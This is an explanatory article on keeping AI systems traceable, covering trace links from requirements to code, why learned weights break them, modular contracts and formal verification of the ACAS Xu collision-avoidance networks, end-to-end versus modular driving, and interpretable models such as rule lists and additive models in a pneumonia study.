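# Keeping AI systems traceable: simpler internal functions and monitoring in operation

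## What does it mean to trace an AI system, and why does learning make it hard?

Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links from a system's behaviour back to its causes, and from a requirement forward to the parts of the system that meet it. Software engineers have practised it for decades, especially on aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a manufacturer must show an authority that the product meets its safety requirements. Traceability is harder to achieve for AI because much of a modern AI system's behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody wrote down the rules behind it. Some engineers try to keep the learned function simple enough for a person to follow, and others record and monitor the system while it runs.

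### Links between requirements, code and tests

The basic unit of traceability is the trace link, a recorded connection between two items. A link can be as simple as a comment in the source code. In an example from *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), a comment above a function contains the number of a requirement, REQ_123. An engineer usually types this comment by hand.

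Most requirements are too general for this, so engineers first refine them. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, separates high-level requirements from low-level ones, which are detailed enough that a programmer can write code from them without further information. Engineers also define a software architecture, which divides the function into components and specifies how they connect. The chain then runs from requirement to refined requirement to code, with tests at each level.

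Engineers read the chain in both directions. If a requirement leads to no code, somebody probably forgot to implement it. Code that leads back to no requirement is either superfluous or, worse, adds a function that nobody asked for. Tracing does not prove that the code is right. Aravantinos and Diehl treat a trace link as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, since it at least forces somebody to think about the justification.

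The effort seems worthwhile. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) includes a summary of an experiment by Patrick Mäder in which 71 people did programming tasks on two existing projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. All of that evidence concerns software that people wrote.

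For AI systems, the list of items to link is much longer. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) defines traceability as the ability to list and verify all the ancestors and descendants of any artifact, such as a dataset, a model file or a prompt template. Its example of missing traceability is LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image-text pairs used to train several popular image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the dataset and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could automate the search for those models, because no software connected the dataset to its descendants.

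Sara Colantonio's encyclopedia entry *Traceability* describes traceability as both tracking the provenance of the data, processes and artifacts that went into a model and continuously monitoring the model's performance after deployment. She includes monitoring because a training set, however large, may not cover the conditions the model meets in use. Even a complete record of how engineers built a system can therefore leave some of its behaviour unexplained.

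### Two neighbouring ideas

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) distinguishes traceability from explainability. Traceability concerns whether anyone can reconstruct how the pipeline used its data, while explainability concerns whether and how a person can make sense of a model's decisions. People often treat these two terms and interpretability as synonyms.

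In its March 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defined explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results. The agency distinguishes two audiences. Pilots need an explanation that fits the situation and arrives in time. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want detail about the model's inner workings, which is close to what researchers call interpretability, an understanding of the internal computation.

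When a bank's model refuses a loan, an explanation gives the applicant a reason, such as that her debts were too high for her income. It may sound convincing but misdescribe the model's computation. Interpretability research would find the parts of the model that combine debt and income, and check whether they drove the decision. A trace identifies the version of the model that ran, the data used to build it and the figures it received that day, but even a complete trace may not include a reason for the refusal.

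### What training produces

A neural network is a function built from many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result a is the unit's activation. Activations change with every input, but the weights and constants, together called parameters, stay the same in a frozen model, which is one that nobody updates while it is in use.

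Training sets the parameters. Engineers collect examples with the correct answers and choose a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's output is. A program then calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this step millions of times turns random starting values into a working network. The engineers then test the network on data held back from training, change the architecture or the settings, and train again until the score stops improving.

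A trained network is hard to read partly because of superposition, the use of the same units to represent many unrelated concepts at once. For example, the activations of two units, which we assume can be positive or negative, give a point in a plane. Three concepts, say "wheel", "rain" and "face", can then correspond to three arrows at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer measures each concept by multiplying the point's coordinates by the matching coordinates of that concept's arrow, adding the products, and setting a negative sum to zero.

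If only "wheel" is present, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, the correct result. If "wheel" and "rain" occur together, the point is (0.5, 0.87) and the measurements become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the right concepts at half strength. As long as the concepts rarely occur together, the network can represent three of them with two units. This makes the network harder to inspect, because the first unit responds to all three concepts and has no single meaning. Ablation, which means switching a part off to see what depends on it, doesn't isolate one concept here either. Without the first unit, "wheel" vanishes and the other two get weaker.

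A network in a physical system is also part of a feedback loop, in which its outputs affect its later inputs. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use automated emergency braking as their example. Sensors observe the road, a learned component turns the observations into a model of the surrounding cars and cyclists, a planner decides whether to brake, and the brakes act. Braking slows the car and the driver behind reacts, so the next camera frame differs from what it would have been without braking. They write the safety condition as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of safe states. This means that emergency braking that starts in a safe state must keep the car in a safe state. Testing on recorded images alone cannot show that the condition holds, because those images do not change when the car brakes.

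### Where the chain breaks

In written software, nearly everything connects through the code. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on linking software artifacts, found that requirements and source code are the hubs of nearly all long trace paths. Code connects to architecture, tests and defects, while requirements connect to regulation and design.

Training removes the link between those hubs. A learned component still contains code, but much the same multiplications and additions could run a network that recognises pedestrians and one that recognises tumours. The difference lies in the weights. No line of the program corresponds to "stop for pedestrians", and normally no single weight does either. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish written artifacts, whose behaviour an engineer can infer by reading them, from trained ones, for which reading is not enough.

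According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers can still trace a requirement to training data, learning parameters and test cases, but typically not to the elements of the model that address it. These links let them show that the model handles particular examples correctly, but not that it meets the requirement in general.

Testing has a related problem. Certifiers of conventional software ask how much of the program the tests have exercised, and the strictest common measure checks every condition in every branch. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) showed that this measure fails for neural networks in one of two ways. With a smooth function such as the arctangent, the units have no branches, so a single test satisfies the measure. With ReLU, every unit is a branch, and 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations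 (about 10³⁰), too many to test. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies, also note that one test case can give 100% coverage, and that uninterpretable weights limit direct links between requirements and implementation.

EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety regulator, acknowledged this problem in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It wrote that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from system to component, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

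### Early proposals for a substitute

Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán listed three places where a trace could end if it cannot end in code, in the proceedings that Antoniol and colleagues published in 2017: a "safety cage" around the opaque network, a human-interpretable model of it, or the examples used to train and test it. Cheng and colleagues proposed a fourth, linking individual units to the features that activate them, but the tools available at the time achieved this only partly in their own case study. Superposition may be one reason, since a unit that serves several concepts has no single feature to link to.

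A year later, Aravantinos and Diehl took a different approach, asking which information is sufficient to produce the code. For written software, that is the low-level requirements and the architecture. They argued that nobody can supply low-level requirements for a network, because if engineers could break "recognise a pedestrian" into precise steps, they would program those steps instead of training a network. The dataset, the network architecture and the learning configuration are sufficient for the training software to produce the network. Their full set of substitutes follows.

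| Written software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements, unchanged |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training dataset, network architecture, learning configuration (loss function, settings, random seeds, software versions) |
| Source code | Code that runs the network, and weight values |
| High-level tests | Validation and test datasets |
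| Low-level tests | No equivalent |

Linking each image in the dataset directly to the requirement does not justify any image in particular. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in urban traffic, for example, every image is urban and has the same link. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore inserted a "domain coverage model", which splits the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image links to a part, and each part links to the requirement. If a part has too many images, the split may be too coarse, and if it has too few, the split may be too fine. They did not specify how many images would be too many.

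They considered linking each weight to the training examples that had influenced it most, but rejected the idea because a reviewer could not interpret the weight. They chose instead to trace the engineers' decisions. Each new version of the network links to the previous version and to that version's score on an agreed metric, so a reviewer can check that every change was an improvement.

They admitted that a developer could cheat by presenting the last attempt as a lucky first one. The SAFECOMP conference rejected the paper in 2019, and the two published the reviews along with it. One reviewer, who otherwise liked the idea of tracing versions, objected that links from requirements to training data give no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the chain of scores, which shows only that each network did better than the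 last on one metric, not what any of them computes.

A second difficulty is that training is not exactly repeatable. Aravantinos and Diehl wanted the dataset, architecture and configuration together to determine the network uniquely. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that, in practice, two runs of the same procedure on the same infrastructure produce different weights, because small differences in processor scheduling and rounding compound over millions of steps. The record therefore describes many possible networks, including the one delivered.

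*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) takes a less strict view. Because the same training data could produce many different models, it holds that certification needs traceability only for what it takes to rebuild the model (architecture, settings and weights) and for the dataset that certifiers test it on. It considers tracing the training data good practice but perhaps not critical. This is enough to check whether a frozen model passes the tests, but it gives little help to an engineer who has to find out why the model failed one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists linking the operating domain (the conditions in which a system is designed to work) to the system's neural networks as a key remaining challenge in aviation.

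### What makes a learned function complex

A trace can pass through a network only if the network is simple enough to follow, and "simple" has several meanings. The easiest to measure is the number of parameters. Another is how much the effect of one input depends on the others. A third is entanglement, the extent to which concepts share units, as in superposition. The last is the size of the smallest circuit, or subset of the network's units and connections, that can carry out a particular task on its own. Researchers look for this circuit by ablating as much as they can while the network can still do the task, and some now measure its size in networks trained to be simple.

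These measures can rank the same networks differently. A model that multiplies each of a million inputs by its own weight and adds up the results has a million parameters, all of them in its circuit. But the inputs don't interact, so anyone can read the effect of an input from its weight. A network with a single hidden layer of 20 ReLU units and about 440 parameters can compute whether the number of ones among 20 binary inputs is odd. Its inputs interact as strongly as possible, because if they are random, knowing 19 of them reveals nothing about the answer. Adding parameters can also reduce entanglement. In the example with "wheel", "rain" and "face", a third unit would let each concept have its own unit, which would make the larger network easier to read.

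Cheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tried to prove a safety rule. They had several networks, all trained on the same data, that used 84 input values to suggest manoeuvres to a car on a motorway. The rule was that a network must never suggest a large leftward velocity when another vehicle is on the left. They translated each network into a set of constraints and used a solver to search for the largest leftward velocity the network could suggest in that situation.

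The solver took 5.4 seconds to find the maximum velocity for a network with four layers of 10 units, 549 seconds with 20 units per layer, and only 28 seconds with 25. The 25-unit network also behaved worse than the 20-unit one, with a maximum of 2.11 metres per second against 0.47. With 60 units per layer, the solver ran out of time before finding the maximum, but it did prove in about three hours that the velocity could never exceed 3 metres per second. The results cover only one network per size, so the order may partly reflect chance in training. They are still a reason not to assume that a smaller network is automatically easier to verify.

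### Following the function and following the behaviour

All of those measures describe the network alone. Rueß and Burton use "complexity" as systems theory does, to describe a system whose parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts and their interactions alone. Their example is a self-driving car in heavy traffic, among human drivers and automated vehicles from other manufacturers. A car with a very simple network could still be complex in this sense. Michael Vierhauser and three co-authors similarly wrote in the 2017 proceedings that, for large systems assembled from other systems, engineers can check some interactions with the environment only in operation, when all the pieces run together for the first time.

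Engineers therefore need to follow both the function inside the learned component and the behaviour of the whole system outside it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case that shows why. A company's assistant searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Within two weeks, engineers rebuild the search index after an update to the search component, tighten an output filter and edit the model's standing instructions. The answers get worse, but response times and error rates stay normal and nothing crashes.

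Even a complete account of the language model's internal computation would show no change in the model, because its weights haven't changed and the fault is in the parts of the system around it. If each answer came with a record of the versions of the index, filter and instructions used to produce it, the team could compare answers from before and after each change and narrow down the cause.

Now suppose the engineers had replaced the language model itself. The same record would let the team trace the fault to the new weights, but no further. The team could go back to the old version if it still had one. But it would have to look inside the new model to learn what in the weights makes the answers worse and which questions will trigger the fault next.

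## Can a complex function be divided into parts that are each easy to check?

Engineers usually handle a complicated function by dividing it into modules, which each do one job and exchange information only through defined interfaces. They can then check each module separately. When the system fails, a record of the values passed between modules helps them find the fault. The same approach works with learned components. Engineers can train several small networks for narrow jobs instead of one large network for the whole task.

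An interface must specify more than the data format. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a perception module that reports a pedestrian should also supply the evidence, the place and time for which the report is valid, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the conditions under which it is reliable. The module also needs a way to report "unknown", so that the next module doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

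Engineers can write such expectations down as a contract, which consists of an assumption about the module's inputs (A) and a guarantee about its outputs (G). A module satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does (A ⇒ G). If A is false, the module satisfies the contract whatever it outputs.

### How guarantees combine

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle. Let d be the true distance in metres and m the distance that the perception module measures.

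| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No rain or snow | m differs from d by at most 2 |
| Controller | Nothing | If m is 32 or less, it commands full braking |
| Brakes | Dry road, speed of at most 20 metres per second | Full braking stops the car within 28 metres |

When the true distance falls to 30 metres, m is at most 32, so the controller commands full braking and the car stops at least 2 metres short of the obstacle. In symbols:

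d ≤ 30 ⇒ m ≤ 32 ⇒ full braking ⇒ the car stops within 28 metres

The whole system now has its own contract, which guarantees that the car does not hit the obstacle if the weather and road are dry, its speed is at most 20 metres per second and it starts more than 30 metres away. The example ignores the short delay between measurements. Each step of the argument uses only the guarantee of the module before it, so a team that replaces the perception network has to recheck only one row of the table.

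A learned module's error can rarely be guaranteed never to exceed 2 metres. Suppose the perception guarantee holds in at least 99% of encounters and the brake guarantee in at least 99.5%. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so at least one guarantee fails in 1.5% of encounters, and the whole chain holds in at least 98.5%. In general, two guarantees with probabilities p₁ and p₂ hold together with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, even if one cause, such as heavy rain, affects both modules. This lower bound falls as modules are added. For ten modules at 99% each it is 90%, and for a hundred it is zero.

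### Aircraft collision avoidance: 45 networks in place of a table

The best-known attempt to check learned parts one by one comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises an uncrewed aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft computers could hold it.

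The table uses seven quantities to score five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. To save memory, engineers trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (for which they chose nine values). Each network takes the other five quantities (a distance, two angles and two speeds) as input and has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

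The function was divided for speed. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the small networks ran about as fast as a table lookup and performed as well as the table in simulation. Their small size also made it feasible to prove properties of them mathematically.

Certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out faults, because a network's inputs are continuous and a fault can lie between any two test points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore built *Reluplex*, a solver that searches for an input that breaks a given rule and proves that the rule holds if no such input exists.

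The solver relies on each ReLU unit being either on (for positive sums) or off (for negative ones). Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can decide whether any input breaks the rule. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to try them all. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

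Reluplex puts off deciding whether each unit is "on" or "off" for as long as possible. It starts with values that may be inconsistent with some of the units and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same unit five times. Each split narrows the range of values that other units can take, which often determines their states too. In many runs, splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest.

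One of the ten properties they checked concerns an intruder nearby on the left. It applies to the network used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and no time remains before the loss of vertical separation. The intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 11 to 23 degrees to the left of the nose, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The aircraft's own speed is 100 to 400 feet per second, and the intruder's is at most 400. The property requires the network to choose a strong right turn in every such situation. Reluplex took about five and a half hours to prove that it does.

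Other properties gave more trouble:

- A limit on the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.
- With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or give the all-clear. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither, contradicting the original table, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.
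- "Clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. The rule failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the engineers decided that this was acceptable, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.

In that last case, the engineers had written the wrong rule, and the proof attempt exposed the mistake as easily as it would have exposed a fault in a network.

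Collision avoidance is not one of the ten properties. Each advisory changes the flight path and also determines which of the 45 networks runs next, so safety depends on a long sequence of outputs. The parts had guarantees, but *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the networks prevent a collision from every starting position. It set out to provide evidence by analysing the whole control loop. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes shrinking the table without machine learning, by storing it as a graph of yes-or-no tests.

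### What verification tools can prove in 2026

Solvers have improved greatly since 2017. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the 13 tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu networks and properties, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property held in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47.

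The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its two developers had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

As in the motorway experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a network's size is a poor guide to whether a tool can verify it. The winner settled all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 on two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers. A proof is reliable only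 if the program that produced it is reliable, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

A harder limit is that some rules can't be written in terms of a network's inputs. The inputs of the ACAS Xu networks are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "an intruder close by on the left" as inequalities, but nobody can do the same for "a pedestrian ahead" using the pixels of a camera image. Most of the competition's image problems therefore test only whether small changes to one picture can alter the network's answer.

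One benchmark avoids this problem by joining two networks. The first generates a picture of a car at a stated distance, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. The rule can then refer to the distance, but a proof covers only pictures the first network can generate.

### Guarantees when some parts are uncertain

Engineers usually have test results for a camera module but no proof of the property they care about. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines test results with proofs. The engineer divides the system into components and writes a contract for each. Evidence for a contract can be a proof checked by the program Lean 4, a stated assumption such as a manufacturer's specification, or a set of simulations.

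For the simulations, the engineer describes the range of possible scenes in a language called Scenic. The tool draws scenes at random, counts how many satisfy the contract, and calculates a lower bound on the true probability of success at a chosen level of confidence. It combines the contracts with the rule p₁ + p₂ − 1 and multiplies the confidence levels. The output is a tree of trace links that connects the guarantee for the whole system to every proof, assumption and test behind it. After a change to one component, engineers can use the tree to find the evidence they must renew.

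The main case study is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera's accuracy is not guaranteed. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both within the permitted error, the median is too, whatever the camera reports, because it always equals one of their readings or lies between them.

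This argument covers 35% of the scenes without any testing, so the tool can run all its simulations on the remaining 65%. A second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, works the same way. The table gives the lower bounds after eight hours of simulation.

| | Scenes covered by proof and assumptions | Bound without the division | Bound with the division | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
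| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the braking system, 15 minutes of simulation with the division gave a better bound than eight hours without it. The proofs were a large part of the work. Writing them by hand took significant time for the braking system, but Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it.

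The braking study simulates its camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance, so the method has not yet been tested on the errors of a real vision network, which tend to cluster in particular conditions. The bounds also apply only to the simulated system, as Vin and colleagues acknowledge.

And 94.59% is far from what carmakers need. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) said that a top-level requirement might be, for example, no more than one collision in a billion hours. To show that by testing alone, at 99.9% confidence, a company would need about seven billion hours without a collision.

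Carmakers try to close this gap with redundancy. Another engineer in the same study described using several sensors and algorithms in parallel, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If their errors were independent, three detectors that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand would all miss the same one only once in a billion cases. But fog or darkness can make several detectors fail at once.

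### Trouble at the interfaces

Habibullah and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies that work on automated driving. Most of these companies' systems already had separate modules, yet the engineers still struggled to locate faults. One said that when a feature misses its target, "it's not very easy to find which module is not working". Modules may also work as intended individually but behave strangely when combined. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, with participants found mostly through contacts in the Swedish car industry, so they show what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are.

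Part of the difficulty is that the contracts are hard to write. Engineers could often work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not what this meant for the perception network, let alone for the people labelling its training images. One participant thought it impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour in requirements at all.

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* that a contract for object recognition typically specifies a certain accuracy, so the module can miss a real pedestrian and still fulfil it. Whether the module achieves that accuracy also depends on how closely current conditions resemble the training data. In one of their examples, a network detects dangerous electric arcs in a switchboard. Engineers who install an identical unit in another switchboard, with different electrical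 loads, can no longer rely on its tested performance. The contract therefore has to assume that the inputs resemble the training data, which is much harder to check than an assumption such as "no rain or snow".

Retraining one module can also disrupt the modules that depend on it. An engineer in the interview study warned that when something in a learned component is slightly off, the result can be "complete degradation of the entire system". In the braking example, a new perception network could keep its error within 2 metres but always overestimate the distance, whereas the old one erred equally in both directions. The proof would still hold, because it relies only on the 2-metre limit. But if the controller were a network trained on the old module's outputs, it would receive inputs unlike those it had learned from. A contract protects the next module only if it covers everything that module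 depends on, and nobody has a full list of what a learned module depends on.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

Some developers conclude that the interfaces between parts should be removed. In a modular driving system, separate stages perceive the surroundings, predict how other road users will move, and plan a path. In an end-to-end system, one network learns the whole task from examples of driving, turning sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands.

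The argument for training a single network end to end is that interfaces between stages discard information. If the perception stage passes on only each pedestrian's position and speed, the planner cannot distinguish a pedestrian at the kerb who is watching the car from one looking at a phone. Zheng and colleagues, who favour explicit interfaces, accept that meaning and uncertainty can get lost at each boundary. Separate training also improves each stage by its own measure. A perception network may score higher for detecting distant parked cars that hardly affect the drive, whereas end-to-end training adjusts every parameter towards better driving. A single network can therefore outperform a pipeline whose stages all score well.

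Tesla argues against dividing the driving function into modules. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI software, described a network that produces driving commands from camera images and other signals. He granted that modular systems may be easier to debug at first, but argued that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined. In one of his examples, a car should wait for chickens that are crossing the road but drive around geese that have settled on it, and it is hard to design an interface between modules that conveys the difference.

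The case for modules is that engineers can check them. Every step of the braking proof refers to m, the measured distance. An end-to-end network may contain no such number, in which case engineers cannot state or prove the intermediate guarantees. They have to test the system as a whole, and after each retraining the earlier results may no longer hold. Investigators also lose the module outputs that would help them reconstruct a crash. Zheng and colleagues propose using large models to build an explicit description of the scene and leaving control to components that engineers can verify.

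Other companies combine the two designs. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described such a system in December 2025. Its components pass each other learned representations, which are long lists of activations, and training adjusts all the components together. The model also outputs objects and road features in readable form, and a separate layer checks the paths it proposes. In January 2026 Nvidia presented a system for Mercedes-Benz that runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional modular one. The system falls back on the modular one when a checking program assigns low confidence to the end-to-end model.

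Readable outputs restore some of the benefits of modules. Engineers can compare the list of objects with the real scene, and a checking program can reject a path that runs through a listed object. But a planner that works from the learned representations may brake for an object that isn't listed or ignore one that is. Proving that the list is always correct would not show that the planner uses it.

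## When can a simple model do the work of a complex one?

That doubt cannot arise if people can read the model that makes the decision, because they are reading the whole computation. Borg, Englund and Durán list such a human-interpretable model as one of the places where a trace could end. For some tasks, these models predict about as well as models that nobody can read.

### Rule lists and scoring systems

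A rule list is a short chain of if-then statements. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
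3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list in data from Broward County, Florida. On those data its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors and informs bail and parole decisions in the United States. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

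share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it removes at least one error per hundred cases. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses theorems to discard most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

A scoring system adds up points, as doctors have long done by hand. Another algorithm produced Rudin's example, which predicts arrest within three years of release. Four of its five items each add one point, including two or more prior arrests and an age of 18 to 24 at release. The fifth, an age of 40 or more, subtracts one. The predicted risk is 26.9% for a score of 0, 50% for a score of 1, and 73.1% for a score of 2.

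### Adding up curves

Points are a crude way to describe a quantity such as age, whose effect may rise, level off or reverse. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a baseline, and each f is a curve that turns one input into a score. If the outcome is yes or no, such as death from pneumonia, E[y] is a probability p, and g turns it into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The probability for a total score s is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear one.

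*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of pneumonia risk. The example below uses roughly the same baseline and scores for age and fever, with the other inputs set to zero to keep the sum short.

| Term | Patient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (a risk of about 10%) | | −2.20 |
| Age | 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature | Above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
| All other terms | | 0 |
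| Total | | −0.85 |

The predicted risk of death is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or 30%. For a 45-year-old with the same fever, the age score is −0.27, the total is −1.47 and the risk is 19%. Nothing else in the model changes the age score, so a doctor who has read the age curve knows how age affects the total in every prediction.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern GAM that learns its curves from small decision trees. All the curves start flat, so at first every patient has the same predicted risk. The program then takes one input, such as age, and compares the predictions with the actual outcomes. If patients over 66 died more often than predicted, it fits a small tree that splits at 66, which slightly raises the curve for ages above 66 and lowers it for ages below. It then moves to the next input, corrects some of the remaining error, and cycles through all the inputs many times. Each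 tree uses only one input, so the trees for age always add up to a curve for age. Caruana and colleagues trained their model this way on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The spread between the resamples also indicated how far to trust each part of a curve.

Some effects depend on two inputs together. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. A pairwise term, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), can represent this, and people can read it as a heat map. With 46 inputs there are 1,035 possible pairs, far more than anyone would read, and many would mostly fit chance patterns. The program therefore learned the single curves first, ranked the pairs by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and kept the best 10, a number chosen by testing on held-out data.

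Even with pairs, a model of this form cannot tell whether the number of ones among 20 random binary inputs is odd. Every curve and heat map is flat, so the model can only guess.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The pneumonia model grew out of a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But another method, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

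Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct the problem, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they still chose logistic regression, a linear model, because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with the networks. In a neural network, the effect of asthma is spread over many weights and can differ with the patient's other data. An engineer could switch the asthma input on and off for many patients and watch the output, but would first have to suspect that the network was handling asthma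 wrongly.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 56 terms, including pairwise ones, on data from 14,199 patients of that period. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got faster or more intensive care. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 account of the work, explains that the rule learner had never produced a rule about chest pain, although the neural network had probably learned the pattern.

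With an assumed asthma score of −0.3, the 86-year-old's predicted risk falls from 30% to 24%. To repair the model, an expert sets that term to zero or redraws it so that asthma raises the risk. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, because a related input such as wheezing could take over part of the effect. The requirement "asthma must never lower the predicted risk" can now be linked to a specific part of the model, a link that training usually destroys.

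Whether the model needs repair depends on its purpose. In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care.

Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. One common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The additive model with pairs reached 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it matched boosted trees at 0.783. The model for this second task had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to review, although a doctor could still list the terms that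 contributed most to one patient's score.

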